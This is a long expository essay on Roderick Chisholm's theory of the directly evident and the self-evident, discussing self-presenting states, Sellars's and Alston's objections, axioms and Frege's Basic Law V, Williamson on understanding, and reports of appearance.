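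Chisholm also stated this idea as a rule, which connects self-presentation with his grades of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it with the other rules from that edition. If a person is in a self-presenting state, then it is evident to him that he is in it. These states include believing, hoping, fearing, being appeared to in some way, and intending or undertaking to do something.

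The 1977 definition drops the earlier formula's reliance on imagining what a reasonable person would answer. A proposition is *self-presenting* for a person at a certain time if it is true then and could not be true then without being evident to that person. "I see Mr. Smith" is not self-presenting, because I might see Mr. Smith in disguise and have no idea who he is. "I am thinking" is self-presenting, if Chisholm is right that nobody can be thinking without it being evident to them that they are.

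"I exist" seems just as secure, and Descartes made it his first certainty. But a woman under an anaesthetic exists, and nothing is evident to her. So "I exist" can be true without being evident, and it is not self-presenting. Chisholm therefore defined *directly evident* more broadly. A proposition is directly evident for a person if it meets two conditions:

- it is contingent, meaning that it might have been false;
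- some proposition that is self-presenting for the person is such that nobody could accept it without accepting this one too.

"I exist" meets both conditions for being directly evident. It is contingent, because the woman might never have been born. While she is thinking, "I am thinking" is self-presenting for her, and nobody could accept that without accepting "I exist". The contingency condition excludes necessary truths such as "7 and 5 are 12", which Chisholm treated separately. Any contingent proposition that is self-presenting is also directly evident, since accepting it includes accepting that same proposition.

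Chisholm's other example is harder to reconcile with his definition of the directly evident. He said that it was directly evident to him, as he wrote, that he did not see a dog. This is not self-presenting, because it is also true of an unconscious person. To be directly evident, then, it has to follow from a self-presenting proposition that nobody could accept without also accepting that they do not see a dog, and "I am thinking" is not such a proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the negations of self-presenting propositions as directly evident, which fits the example better than it fits the definition.

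*Chisholm and the Foundation Theory of Justification* objects that if the directly evident is whatever the self-presenting entails, then chains of justification cannot properly end there. This is a good objection to a definition that uses entailment alone, because "I am thinking" entails many things that the thinker has never noticed. Chisholm's definition avoids it by also requiring that anyone who accepts the self-presenting proposition must accept the entailed one. But "I exist" remains an odd place for justification to end. If someone asks the woman what justifies her in thinking that she exists, she can answer that she is thinking. She would have to repeat herself only if asked what justifies her in thinking that, because "I am thinking" is self-presenting.

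The dissertation also argues that few of the states Chisholm calls self-presenting satisfy his definition. For example, a three-year-old may believe that there is milk in her cup before she has any idea what a belief is. Chisholm held that a proposition cannot be evident to someone who does not understand it, so she has the belief, but it is not evident to her that she does. Similarly, the man who believes that Albuquerque is in New Mexico presumably still believes it in dreamless sleep. If nothing is evident to him then, "I believe that Albuquerque is in New Mexico" fails the definition for the same reason as "I exist".

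### From propositions to properties

Chisholm soon abandoned the 1977 definitions, which need the special first-person propositions that he gave up in 1979. For it to be evident to the man that he believes that Socrates is mortal, some proposition has to be evident to him. It cannot be the one that other people express by using his name, because he might forget who he is and still know what he believes. It is hard to say what other proposition it could be.

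Chisholm's solution was to do without such a proposition. A sad man attributes the property of being sad to himself, and can do so without any concept that picks him out from everyone else. So in his later writings Chisholm applied "self-presenting" to properties. On his 1982 account, a property is self-presenting if nobody could have it, consider whether they have it, and fail to believe that they do. His rule was that if someone has such a property and considers whether they have it, then it is certain for them that they have it. The rule also deals with the child and the sleeper, since neither is considering whether they have such a property.

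A few years later Chisholm again changed the condition. *Post-Classical Chisholmian Internalism* quotes an autobiographical essay in which he says that if a person has a property of this sort and attributes it to himself, the attribution is evident in the strongest sense. In the 1989 edition of *Theory of Knowledge* he uses the same structure, with "certain" as the grade. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, he appeals in that edition to the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong for the idea that states of mind are self-presenting.

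| Version | What gives the person this justification | Must the person accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Being in the state | No |
| 1977 | The truth of the proposition, if it could not be true without being evident | No |
| 1982 | Having the property and considering whether one has it | Considering it brings acceptance |
| Later essay, and 1989 | Having the property and attributing it to oneself | Yes |

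Chisholm changed his answer to whether a proposition can be evident to someone who does not accept it. In 1977 he held that it can, because the grades compare attitudes that a person might take, and accepting something can be the most reasonable attitude for a person who has not yet taken it. Suppose a man is absorbed in an argument about Socrates and has not thought about his own state of mind. On the 1977 account, it is evident to him that he believes that Socrates is mortal, but he does not know it, because knowledge also requires acceptance. Alston remarked that this makes "self-presenting" a slightly unhappy name, since a person might fail to notice something so obvious. On the later accounts, a proposition has the high grade only for someone who accepts it.

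The 1982 version clashed with Chisholm's view at that time that a reasonable belief is one that helps a person do an intellectual duty. In *Classical Chisholmian Internalism*, Plantinga objects that people can try to do only what they might fail to do. If a sad man who considers whether he is sad cannot help believing that he is, then believing it is not a way of trying to do his duty, let alone the best way. He can choose whether to consider the question. Chisholm's later work avoids this objection because he no longer explained reasonableness by duty.

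### Sellars's dilemma

Chisholm took the title of his 1964 chapter from a phrase used by Wilfrid Sellars, the most influential critic of the given. In *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, Sellars (1956) argued that nobody can know by looking that a thing is green without already knowing much else. He discussed Chisholm's formula in *Epistemic Principles*, a lecture published in 1975.

Sellars began with a puzzle about reasons. If a belief is reasonable, there must be a reason for it, and the reason must apparently be something other than the belief itself. The believer also has to have this reason. It is not enough that a reason exists somewhere. Chisholm's formula offers a fact as the reason, and in our man's case this suggests an inference:

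- I believe that Socrates is mortal.
- So it is reasonable for me to think that I believe that Socrates is mortal.

Sellars asked what principle could authorise this step. For the first line to support the second, he said, the first line has to have some authority, which means that it has to be reasonable for the man to accept it. If we write this in, we get:

- It is reasonable for me to think it a fact that I believe that Socrates is mortal.
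- So it is reasonable for me to think that I believe that Socrates is mortal.

To think it is a fact that Socrates is mortal is the same as to think that Socrates is mortal, so a man who cites this fact has not explained why his belief is reasonable. The fact alone does not yet give him a reason, and if he appeals to his reasonable belief in the fact, he assumes the reasonableness he was trying to explain.

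Some philosophers would say that the man starts from a direct awareness of the fact, which involves no concepts and is not a belief, and that this awareness makes his belief reasonable. Sellars thought that Chisholm was implicitly committed to this view, because Chisholm wrote of states of affairs that present themselves to a person. Sellars compared apprehending a fact with hitting a ball. A batter who hits must hit something, but a batter who swings may miss. If apprehending is like hitting, someone can seem to apprehend a fact without doing so, and a person who wants to know that he has apprehended one needs a way to tell the difference. Sellars concluded that direct awareness solves the problem only verbally.

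He also explained why some beliefs seem to justify themselves. He used a deliberately simple model in which thinking something is, in the basic case, saying it aloud and meaning it. Jones, who has learned how to use the words, looks at the table and says, "Lo! Here is a red apple," without inferring this from anything. But if someone asks him to defend it, he can argue that because he said those words spontaneously and nothing unusual was going on, there is good reason to think a red apple is there.

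This defence is an inference whose main premise is that the very belief in question has just occurred in those circumstances. Sellars thought that Chisholm had noticed this pattern but misread it, taking the belief to need no inference to justify it. Sellars admitted that Chisholm's examples are about states of mind, not apples, but said that he himself had treated knowledge of our own minds the same way elsewhere.

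Sellars's argument, applied to our man, would be that the thought "I believe that Socrates is mortal" has just occurred to him, that people who have learned to talk about their beliefs rarely have such thoughts when they are false, and so that he probably does believe it. His reason would then be the occurrence of a thought about his belief, whereas for Chisholm it is the belief about Socrates itself. But Sellars's premise is also a report of a state of mind, so the friend can ask what justifies the man in thinking that this thought has just occurred to him.

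Sellars answered a similar question in the same lecture. Suppose a woman reasons that there appears to her to be a pink cube here, so it is highly reasonable for her to believe that there is a pink object here. A sceptic says that she also needs the premise that she knows how things appear to her. Sellars agreed that she implies that she knows this, but denied that her reasoning needs it as a premise to be good.

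That seems right, but Chisholm can make the same reply. The man's believing that Socrates is mortal can make it evident to him that he believes it. He needs no premises, not even "it is reasonable for me to think that I believe it." Chisholm's rule states when the man is justified, and he does not have to reason from it. The Internet Encyclopedia points out that this rule differs in kind from the others that Chisholm's questions bring up, because it requires only that something be true, not that the person be justified in believing something else.

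Sellars could answer that Jones, unlike Chisholm's man, knows that when he says such things in normal conditions, they are generally true. Sellars's 1956 argument is about whether people need this kind of knowledge before they can know anything by observation, and coherentists have made it central to their case. Without that argument, the dilemma shows only that the man cannot use the fact as a premise in arguing for his belief, and Chisholm does not need him to.

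### Alston's two levels

Alston took seriously the idea that a proposition about a person's present thoughts could be evident just because it is true, but he objected that Chisholm claimed more than this. In the 1964 chapter, the friend asks what justifies the man in thinking that he believes that Socrates is mortal, or in thinking that he *knows* that he believes it, as if these were the same question. But "I believe that Socrates is mortal" is about the man and Socrates, while "I know that I believe that Socrates is mortal" is also about how well justified he is.

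Alston found the same confusion in the 1977 edition. In Chisholm's definition of "self-presenting", which concerns the lower claim, the truth of a proposition makes it evident. But in the formula he kept from 1966, which concerns the higher claim, its truth justifies the person in thinking that he knows it, or in counting it as evident. When the man says that his justification for thinking he knows that he is thinking of Albuquerque is simply that he is thinking of it, Chisholm comments that he has justified a proposition by reiterating it. But the man hasn't reiterated the proposition, because his answer leaves out the part about knowing.

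Alston used Chisholm's own definitions to argue that merely being thirsty cannot justify my claim that it is evident to me that I am thirsty. Calling a proposition evident to me ranks accepting it above withholding it. Alston regarded this as an evaluation, and thought that I can be justified in an evaluation only if I have some grounds, perhaps unspoken, for the standard I am applying. Being thirsty does not provide them. Calling the proposition evident also ranks it against everything else I might believe, and being thirsty gives me no information about that ranking. If it did, Alston wrote, "the humblest thirster after drink would be a master of epistemology."

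Chisholm can answer the first half of this argument. As a particularist, he held that we can recognise cases of knowledge before we have any general standard. If so, the man may be justified in thinking he knows what he believes without having grounds for a standard. The second half is harder to answer, because it is hard to see how merely wanting a glass of water could justify anyone in ranking a proposition against all others.

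One could also defend the formula as ordinary speech. When someone asks "How do you know?", we normally give our reason for the thing itself. The woman who says she saw the clock this morning is not offering a theory of knowledge. On this reading, the man who says "I do believe it" gives the ground that makes his belief knowledge, without trying to prove that it meets the standard for knowledge. This is probably the most natural way to understand the exchange about Socrates. But Chisholm wrote of being justified in *counting* something as evident, so if this is what he meant, he claimed more than he needed to.

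Alston also looked for support in Chisholm's principles about knowing that one knows. Some philosophers hold that nobody can know something without knowing that they know it. Chisholm rejected this, because a person might know many things before having the concept of knowledge. He accepted the weaker principle that if something is evident to a person, and the person considers whether it is evident, then it is evident to them that it is evident.

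Alston replied that this principle leaves open what makes the higher claim evident. Considering the question may give the man something new, such as the recognition that his belief is of the kind that is evident whenever it is true. Gilbert Harman suggested a way to strengthen Chisholm's case. Both the man's believing and his considering the question are states of mind, so the proposition that he is in both states is self-presenting. If Chisholm's principle is a necessary truth, whenever he is in both states it is evident to him that his belief about himself is evident. Harman concluded that the higher claim would be directly evident too. Alston answered that this does not show that the belief alone makes the higher claim evident, since the argument also requires the man to consider the question.

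Alston therefore advised Chisholm to drop the claim about knowing and keep the definition. Most of the theory survives this change. The truth of "I believe that Socrates is mortal" still makes that proposition evident to the man, and its justification still doesn't come from any other belief, so it can end a chain of questions. Chisholm can keep his principle about considering whether something is evident. The friend can also keep asking questions, as long as she asks "What justifies you in thinking that you believe that?" and doesn't mention knowing. When the man replies that he does believe it, he now does repeat the proposition she asked about.

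Dropping the higher claim also helps against Sellars, whose version of the formula concerns what justifies a person in *claiming that his belief is reasonable*. That is a higher claim, so the bare fact cannot support it. Sellars's objection to direct awareness depends on the same shift to a higher claim. He asked how a person could know *that* he had apprehended a fact, but a defender of direct awareness may reply that the person only has to apprehend it.

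Chisholm does lose something, because he wanted people to be able to find out, just by thinking, which of their beliefs are justified. If the fact that the man believes that Socrates is mortal makes evident only the proposition that he believes it, then he needs something more to discover that this proposition is evident. According to the principle about considering the question, he can discover it, but Alston's criticism leaves Chisholm unable to explain how.

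Chisholm's view also raises the question of why truth is enough in this case but not for "there can be no life on the moon". Alston thought the view is plausible only because we assume that our own conscious thoughts and sensations register with us in some very direct and reliable way. Chisholm did not use this explanation. He held that it is reasonable to trust a source only if one has grounds for thinking it reliable, and someone who says what he believes has usually never considered whether he has such grounds. Chisholm could say instead that the rule is basic, and that we accept it because it gives the right results in cases like these. If he accepted Alston's explanation, he would have to ask whether a perceptual belief, such as that there is a key in the lock, could be basic for the same reason.

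## "All squares are rectangles": self-evident truths of reason

The man who believes that Socrates is mortal can report his belief because it is his own. Suppose a girl learning geometry says that all squares are rectangles, and her brother asks what justifies her belief. Measuring squares would not improve her answer. She might say that a rectangle is a figure with four straight sides and four right angles, and that a square is a rectangle with equal sides. If he then asks why a rectangle with equal sides has to be a rectangle, she can only tell him to think about it again.

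Chisholm held that the girl, like the man, has reached a proposition whose justification doesn't come from any other belief. The man's belief makes it evident to him that he has it. But squares were rectangles before anyone existed to think about them, so their being rectangles cannot make anything evident to the girl in that way.

### From axioms to theorems

The traditional word for such a truth is "axiom". Gottlob Frege, the German logician who did most to create modern logic, described an axiom as a thought that people know to be true although they cannot prove it by reasoning. Aristotle had said that no other proposition is better known than an axiom. Chisholm drew on both in the 1989 edition of *Theory of Knowledge*, where, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, he gave four definitions:

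- A proposition is an *axiom* if it is necessarily such that it is true and, for every person, if that person accepts it, then it is certain for that person.
- A proposition is *axiomatic for* a person if it is an axiom and the person accepts it.
- A person *knows* a proposition *a priori* if the person accepts it, and there is some proposition *e* such that *e* is axiomatic for the person and it is also axiomatic for the person that *e* implies it.
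- A proposition is *a priori* if it is possible that someone knows it a priori.

Besides the proposition about squares, Chisholm's examples of axioms include "The sum of 5 and 3 is 8" and "If some men are Greeks, then some Greeks are men".

Suppose the girl goes on to conclude that all squares have four right angles. Let *e* be the proposition that all squares are rectangles and all rectangles have four right angles. This is necessarily true, and if Chisholm is right about such propositions, it is certain for anyone who accepts it. She accepts it, so it is axiomatic for her. It is just as obvious that if *e* is true, then all squares have four right angles. She accepts this implication too, so it is also axiomatic for her. Since she accepts the conclusion as well, she knows it a priori.

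Without the condition about the implication, a person who happened to believe a consequence of an axiom would know it a priori, even if they had never noticed the connection. But the condition is not quite enough, because the girl might accept *e*, see what it implies, and still believe the conclusion only because a fortune-teller told her. Philip Kitcher raised this kind of difficulty in 1992 for anyone who defines justification by logical relations among a person's beliefs. Chisholm could meet it by adding that she must believe the conclusion because of the axiom.

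### Leibniz's parallel

Leibniz held that we know first truths of reason, such as "A is A", as immediately as first truths of fact about our own minds, and that nobody can prove either. Chisholm adopted this parallel and looked in each case for a necessary connection with being evident. According to his 1982 essay, if a man wishes he were on the moon, it must be evident to him that he wishes it, and if he believes an axiom, the axiom must be evident to him.

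On the accounts of 1977 and 1982, the parallel is incomplete because a truth of reason has to be accepted before it is certain for anyone, whereas having the wish is enough to make it certain for the man that he has it. Some versions also require him to consider whether he has it. A baby has never considered whether squares are rectangles, and a confused adult may think that they are not. The difference is smaller in 1989, because by then Chisholm also required a person to attribute a state of mind to himself before it was certain for him that he was in it.

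Something about the girl must still explain why accepting this proposition makes it certain for her, when accepting that there is no life on the moon would not. Leibniz, crediting the Scholastics (the philosophers of the medieval universities), answered that such propositions are evident as soon as a person understands their terms. Chisholm followed him and described an axiom as a necessary proposition that one cannot understand "without thereby knowing that it is true."

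One possible explanation of how understanding could do this is that the predicate is already contained in the subject. Kant called such propositions *analytic* and all others *synthetic*. In Chisholm's version, "All squares are rectangles" is analytic because to think of a square is to think of something that is both equilateral and a rectangle, and neither property implies the other. To analyse "Every square has a shape" in the same way, we would need a property that, combined with having a shape, makes something a square but does not itself imply having a shape. Nobody seems able to name one. Chisholm also thought that nobody had shown "Nothing that is red is blue" to be analytic, and he suggested that arithmetic and some judgments about what is good in itself might be synthetic too. If such propositions are synthetic, people know some truths of reason without finding the predicate in the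 subject, so containment cannot be the whole explanation.

### Long proofs

The girl's derivation has one step, and she can hold all of it in her mind, but most theorems need many more. Descartes thought that people know a conclusion by deduction if they remember having deduced it step by step from things they know by intuition, even if they can no longer recall each step. Chisholm disagreed. *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* quotes his argument from the 1977 edition that someone who relies on memory during a proof uses as premises "contingent propositions about what we happen to remember". Such a person may have demonstrative knowledge in a broad sense, but not an a priori demonstration.

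The 1989 definitions lead to the same result. Suppose an axiom obviously implies a lemma, and the lemma obviously implies a theorem, but the axiom does not obviously imply the theorem. The lemma is not an axiom, so a person cannot use it as the starting point *e*. They could combine the axiom and both steps into one long proposition and use that, but if the proof ran to forty pages, nobody could take in the whole combination. Chisholm's 1982 account required only that it be evident to a person that axioms entail the theorem, and a good textbook might make this evident to a student who had never seen the proof.

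Tyler Burge replied in 1993 that all reasoning takes time and so relies on memory. In his view, memory keeps the earlier steps available without adding a premise about the reasoner, so the conclusion can still be a priori. *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* argues that Burge may be right on some theories of justification, but not on those like Chisholm's, which require people to be able to call up their reasons. A mathematician who has finished a long proof cannot call up all of it. She could argue instead that she seems to remember proving the theorem and would not seem to remember this unless she had, but neither premise is a truth of reason. Even with a short proof, her a priori justification lasts only until she forgets the proof.

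The paper calls this a "pyrrhic victory" for Chisholm, because if a person must have a complete proof available, hardly anyone is justified in believing any difficult theorem. But Chisholm thought that memory gives some justification of its own, so he can say that the mathematician still knows her theorem. He has to add that she knows it partly through a truth of fact about what she seems to remember. The theorem itself remains a priori, since under the fourth definition it is enough that someone with a larger mind could take in the whole proof at once. It is still strange that she knows the theorem a priori while she has the proof in mind and in some other way once she relies on memory.

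### Frege's Basic Law V

Frege wanted to show that arithmetic follows from logic alone. In *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, whose first volume appeared in 1893, he set out a few basic laws and began to derive the truths of arithmetic from them. The fifth concerns what he called the extension of a concept, which is roughly the collection of everything the concept applies to. According to Law V, the collection of Fs is the same as the collection of Gs if and only if every F is a G and every G is an F. For instance, the collection of equilateral rectangles is the same as the collection of squares. Frege also assumed that every concept has a collection.

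In June 1902, while the second volume of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a contradiction. Most collections are not members of themselves. The collection of squares, for example, is not a square. Call something N if it is the collection of Fs, for some concept F, and is not itself F. Let *r* be the collection of all the things that are N, and ask whether *r* is N.

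- Suppose that *r* is N. Then, for some concept F, *r* is the collection of Fs and *r* is not F. But *r* is also the collection of Ns. By Law V, exactly the same things are F as are N, so *r* is not N.
- Suppose that *r* is not N. Then *r* is the collection of Ns and is not itself N, which is just what it takes to be N. So *r* is N.

Either answer leads to its opposite. Frege added an afterword to the second volume admitting that Law V had never seemed to him as obvious as the others.

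Frege's mistake about Law V does not refute Chisholm, who defines axioms so that they must be true. Since Law V is false, it was never an axiom, and it was never certain for Frege in Chisholm's sense, however sure of it he felt. Chisholm can still say that no axiom has ever turned out to be false, but only because of how he defines the word. Before Russell's letter, Frege could not have used the definition to rule out Law V, since he would first have had to know that it was false.

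Chisholm would probably have answered that, as a particularist, he began from cases of knowledge and was not offering a test. The girl can be certain that all squares are rectangles without being certain that this is an axiom, just as the man can be justified in thinking that he believes something without having settled whether he knows it. That she cannot certify her axioms does not by itself remove her justification for accepting them.

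This reply protects the girl's belief but is hard to reconcile with Chisholm's view that people can tell by reflection which of their beliefs are justified. Russell's argument needed no observation, so reflection could expose the mistake. But Frege had reflected on his laws for at least nine years, more carefully than almost anyone, without finding it. The girl is in a better position than he was, because Law V covers every concept, including those nobody has thought of, while the proposition about squares has few consequences and she can check most of them.

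Frege was surely not unreasonable to accept Law V before 1902, but he had no justification for it under Chisholm's four definitions, since it was not an axiom in Chisholm's sense and did not follow from one.

### Audi on adequate understanding

The American philosopher Robert Audi, who has defended self-evidence in ethics as well as in logic, gives a more relaxed account. According to *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence* (Dabbagh 2018), he defines a self-evident proposition as a truth such that anyone who adequately understands it is thereby justified in believing it, and anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it. A person can adequately understand such a proposition without believing it. In *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification*, Audi (2018) adds that self-evident propositions need not be obvious or impossible to prove, and that people can rationally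 dispute them. He also says that adequate understanding requires more than knowing what a sentence means. A person must be able to apply the proposition to a wide range of cases and see some of what follows from it.

One of Chisholm's examples is that if there have never been any siblings, there have never been any first cousins. Most people have to think for a moment to see this, but once they realize that first cousins are the children of siblings, they don't need to check family records.

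Dabbagh attributes another example to Audi: "The mother-in-law of my father's son-in-law is my mother." This is false as it stands, because if my father has a married daughter by another woman, her husband's mother-in-law is not my mother. Readers who work through the proposition may well agree with it, but those who find it self-evident have overlooked this case.

Audi distinguishes "hard" from "soft" self-evidence. When a proposition is hard self-evident, a person understands it at once and cannot help believing it, nothing could defeat its justification, and no other proposition is better justified. Audi finds many of these in logic and mathematics. Soft cases have none of these features, and he includes among them basic moral principles, such as the principle that we have some duty to keep our promises. A person can therefore lose their justification for believing a soft self-evident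 truth, for example on hearing a clever argument against it. Chisholm's definition of an axiom does not allow this, because an axiom is certain for everyone who accepts it.

Audi's account therefore suits a fallibilist better than Chisholm's, but it does not help with Law V. Dabbagh points out that Audi, too, requires a self-evident proposition to be true, so only an apparently self-evident one can turn out to be false. Audi could say that Frege did not adequately understand Law V, because he had missed one of its consequences. But then nobody can be sure they adequately understand a proposition until they know that it does not lead to a contradiction.

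*Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* argues that understanding a proposition cannot justify anyone in believing it, but intuition can. Dabbagh likewise treats intuitions as more basic than self-evidence, and describes them as states in which something seems true to the intellect, much as a wall may look white to the eye. On this view, Frege was justified in accepting Law V, which seemed true to him when he thought about it, until he read Russell's letter. But if a falsehood can have this sort of justification, seeming true is not enough to make a truth of reason certain. Intuitions of this kind would support a modest foundationalism about logic and mathematics.

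### "Every vixen is a vixen"

Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), attacked the connection between understanding and belief. He imagined Peter, who thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. Peter has also come to believe, from the internet, that there are no foxes, and so no vixens. He therefore denies the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen." Stephen doesn't accept the sentence either, because his theory of vague words implies that it is neither true nor false. Both have published articles on the logic of "every" and intend to use the word in its ordinary sense.

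Many children deny that a square is a rectangle because they think rectangles must be longer one way than the other. They change their minds once someone explains the word. Peter needs no such explanation, since he uses "every" as fluently as anyone and disagrees with other people about what follows from it.

The University of Notre Dame's *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a seminar handout on Williamson's chapter, separates three possible claims about a sentence: that everyone who understands it accepts it, that they all know it, and that they are all justified in believing it. If Peter understands the sentence but refuses to believe it, he is a counterexample to the first claim and also to the second, since people do not know what they do not believe. The third claim is harder to refute, because Peter might still be justified in believing the sentence.

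Peter therefore refutes Chisholm's remark that one cannot understand an axiom without knowing that it is true, but not his definition, which concerns only people who accept the axiom. Audi's account is also unaffected, since he never said that understanding brings belief. But both philosophers still need the claim about justification, which Williamson challenges by asking what "understanding" means. It may mean what all competent speakers have in common, but Peter has that without knowing the sentence to be true. Or it may include everything a particular person brings to the sentence, such as skill in logic, but then the sentence is not special, because people come to know any truth by understanding it and using the relevant skills.

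Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, answers that misleading beliefs can keep people from recognizing a good justification they have. Someone who sees a fox in New York may be convinced that there are no foxes there and that the animal is a local breed of dog. What she sees still gives her good reason to think it is a fox. In the same way, Peter's understanding may justify him in believing that every vixen is a vixen, although his theories prevent him from seeing this.

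Boghossian also defends a weaker connection between understanding and assent. A logician might come to doubt, for theoretical reasons, that "Mary ate the apple and the pear" implies "Mary ate the apple". She may still find the inference compelling when she sets her theory aside, and that may be all that understanding "and" requires. Williamson replied that over the years she could lose even this inclination and still understand the word. Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, doubts this. If she no longer has any idea why anyone finds the inference compelling, it is not clear that she means by "and" what we do.

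Wikforss (2010), in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, takes a position between them. She agrees with Williamson that denying a single sentence does not show that a speaker is incompetent, but thinks that competence depends on a person's beliefs taken together. This is plausible, since someone who was wrong about nearly everything to do with vixens would hardly have the concept of a vixen. But it does little to help Chisholm, because it does not identify any particular sentence that everyone who understands it has to accept.

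### Quine and the possibility of revision

Williamson's picture of language owes much to W. V. Quine, who argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that we test our beliefs against experience as a group. When an observation conflicts with our beliefs, we can keep any statement by changing enough of the others. Quine also argued that we can give up any statement, even a law of logic, and he mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law that every statement is either true or not (the law of excluded middle).

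H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956. If someone says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic, we will not believe him, but we can imagine the child proving us wrong. If he says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists he means it literally, we will conclude that he does not know what one of his words means. On this view, people could come to say "Some three-year-olds are adults", but they would mean something else by the words. Williamson thinks that a competent speaker could foolishly believe the sentence in its ordinary sense, and explain away the evidence by supposing that many three-year-olds pretend to be eighteen in order to vote, or that polluted local water slows development.

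Chisholm's definition allows for people to stop accepting a statement, so he has a problem only if they could have good reason to stop. Suppose Stephen's arguments about vague words are very good, and a colleague who cannot answer them still accepts that every vixen is a vixen. If the arguments make it even slightly less reasonable for her to accept this than to accept something else, then the statement is not certain for her, and so it is not an axiom for anybody.

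Defenders of the a priori sometimes reply that revision itself depends on logic. To see that an observation counts against a theory, we have to see that the theory implies something false, and that a theory with false consequences is false. This shows that nobody could reasonably give up all of logic at once, but not that any particular law is safe. Frege gave up Law V, which he had taken to be a law of logic, though because of a contradiction rather than an observation.

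Chisholm therefore has to hold that no argument or experience could make "All squares are rectangles" less than certain for someone who accepted it. This may be true of squares, and it is hard to imagine such an argument. But foundationalism does not require a claim this strong. The girl's belief is basic if her justification comes from understanding what she believes, or from its seeming true to her when she thinks about it, and not from her other beliefs.

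## "This appears white": reports of appearance and the speckled hen

Late in the fourth century, Augustine replied to the sceptics of Plato's Academy, who held that nobody can know anything. He pointed out that, whatever colour a thing really is, a person can still say, "I know that this appears white to me." Someone who tastes a thing can likewise swear that it is sweet to his palate, and Augustine thought "no trickery of the Greeks" could take this knowledge from him.

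Chisholm quoted the passage in 1964 to introduce reports of appearance as another kind of basic proposition. If a friend asks a man what justifies him in thinking that the thing appears white to him, he can only answer that it does, just as he could only repeat that he believed that Socrates was mortal. Chisholm held that reports of belief and hope also justify themselves, whereas some earlier philosophers had thought that only reports of appearance do. But he needed reports of appearance more than the others, since people form their beliefs about keys and clocks mostly from how things look, sound and feel.

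Chisholm did not think people spend their time noticing appearances. He agreed with Dewey that we start with beliefs about whole things, and turn to colours and sounds only when those beliefs have failed us and we need to check them.

### Appearing without an appearance

"Appears" often just softens a claim. Someone who says that General de Gaulle appears to have been successful is reporting a hesitant belief, and Chisholm set this use aside. Suppose instead that a woman looks at a white wall that she knows is lit by red lamps. The wall appears red to her, but she does not believe, even hesitantly, that it is red.

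Many philosophers explained such cases by saying that the woman is aware of a *sense-datum*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data* describes sense-data as alleged objects that depend on the mind and have exactly the properties they appear to have. On this theory, the woman is aware of something red, although the wall is white.

Chisholm wanted to avoid these objects, partly because he saw no need to add them to the world. He also thought that a basic report must not imply that anything is there. Suppose a man hallucinates a green table and says that he seems to see one. If he means that a green sense-datum exists and is appearing to him, his friend can fairly ask what justifies him in thinking that there is such an object. He would have to defend a theory of perception, and the questions would go on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out how Chisholm changed the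 wording of a report, step by step, until it named no object:

- "Something appears white to me" implies that there is a thing that appears.
- "I have a white appearance" leaves out the thing, but "appearance" is a noun and seems to name an object of another sort.
- "I am appeared white to" names nothing except the speaker, but "white" is still an adjective and needs something to describe.
- "I am appeared whitely to", or "I sense whitely", turns the adjective into an adverb, which describes how the speaker is sensing.

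Ordinary language has similar pairs. "He has a limp" means only that he limps, not that he owns an object called a limp. Chisholm admitted that his wording was awkward and did not want anyone to talk that way, but it let him treat dreams, hallucinations and ordinary seeing alike, because a person can sense whitely whether or not anything white is there.

Changing the wording shows that a person can report how he is sensing without taking a view about sense-data, and a basic report needs no more than that. It does not prove that there are no sense-data. Frank Jackson raised a harder problem in the 1970s, about arrangements. Someone who sees a red square beside a green triangle senses redly, greenly, squarely and triangularly. So does someone who sees a green square beside a red triangle, although things appear different to them. Chisholm would need a single adverb for the whole arrangement,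 and for a complicated scene it would be hard to call that adverb simple.

### Reichenbach's objection

Reichenbach, whose blind posits Chisholm had rejected, did not think reports of appearance were basic. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938) he argued that someone who says "this appears white" is comparing the thing in front of him with things he has seen before, and means something like "this looks the way white things usually look". The speaker can be asked to justify that claim, and would have to cite what he remembers about white things such as snow and paper.

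Reichenbach anticipated the reply that the report concerns only the present. He answered that such a report would be empty, like giving the present object a number. The number would be useless until the speaker gave it to other objects too, and then he would be comparing them.

Chisholm considered this the most convincing argument against his view. He replied that "appears white" has two uses. In the *comparative* use, as he defined it in 1977, saying that something appears blue means that it appears in a certain way and that blue things may normally be expected to appear in that way. A report of this kind does depend on beliefs about other things. In the *noncomparative* use, the speaker describes the way of appearing itself, and only these reports can be basic.

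To show that the noncomparative use exists, Chisholm considered the sentence "Things that are white may normally be expected to appear white." Someone who says this seems to be saying something significant. But if "appear white" meant "appear the way white things normally appear", the sentence would mean only that white things normally appear the way white things normally appear.

This argument does not rule out every comparison. Reichenbach could say that the sentence compares white things with a familiar sample and means, for example, that white things normally look the way fresh snow looks. That reading is informative and still depends on memories of snow.

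Chisholm also traced the objection to a general theory, which he found among both pragmatists and idealists, that to think about anything is to relate it to something else. He agreed that to tell his friend how a thing looks, a man has to compare it with something she knows. But the man may be able to think about how it looks without telling anyone. If thinking about one thing always required thinking about a second, it is unclear why thinking about the second would not require a third. The theory would also make "I believe that Socrates is mortal" a comparison, so nothing would justify itself. Blanshard, who held a theory of this kind, conceded that it made him something of a sceptic. According to Chisholm, Lewis's early book led to scepticism too, and by 1946 Lewis had accepted that we grasp some appearances directly.

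The last version of the objection is that when the man says "this appears white", he assumes that he is using "white" as he and other people have used it before, so his report seems to be about those earlier occasions. Chisholm answered with the example of a Frenchman, not yet sure of his English, who says "There are apples in the basket" when he means that there are potatoes. (The French for "potatoes" is literally "apples of the earth".) If we correct his English, we don't show that he was wrong about what is in the basket. In the same way, the man may be wrong about the English word "white" and still be right about how the thing appears to him. His justification for choosing a word is separate from his justification for the thought he uses it to express.

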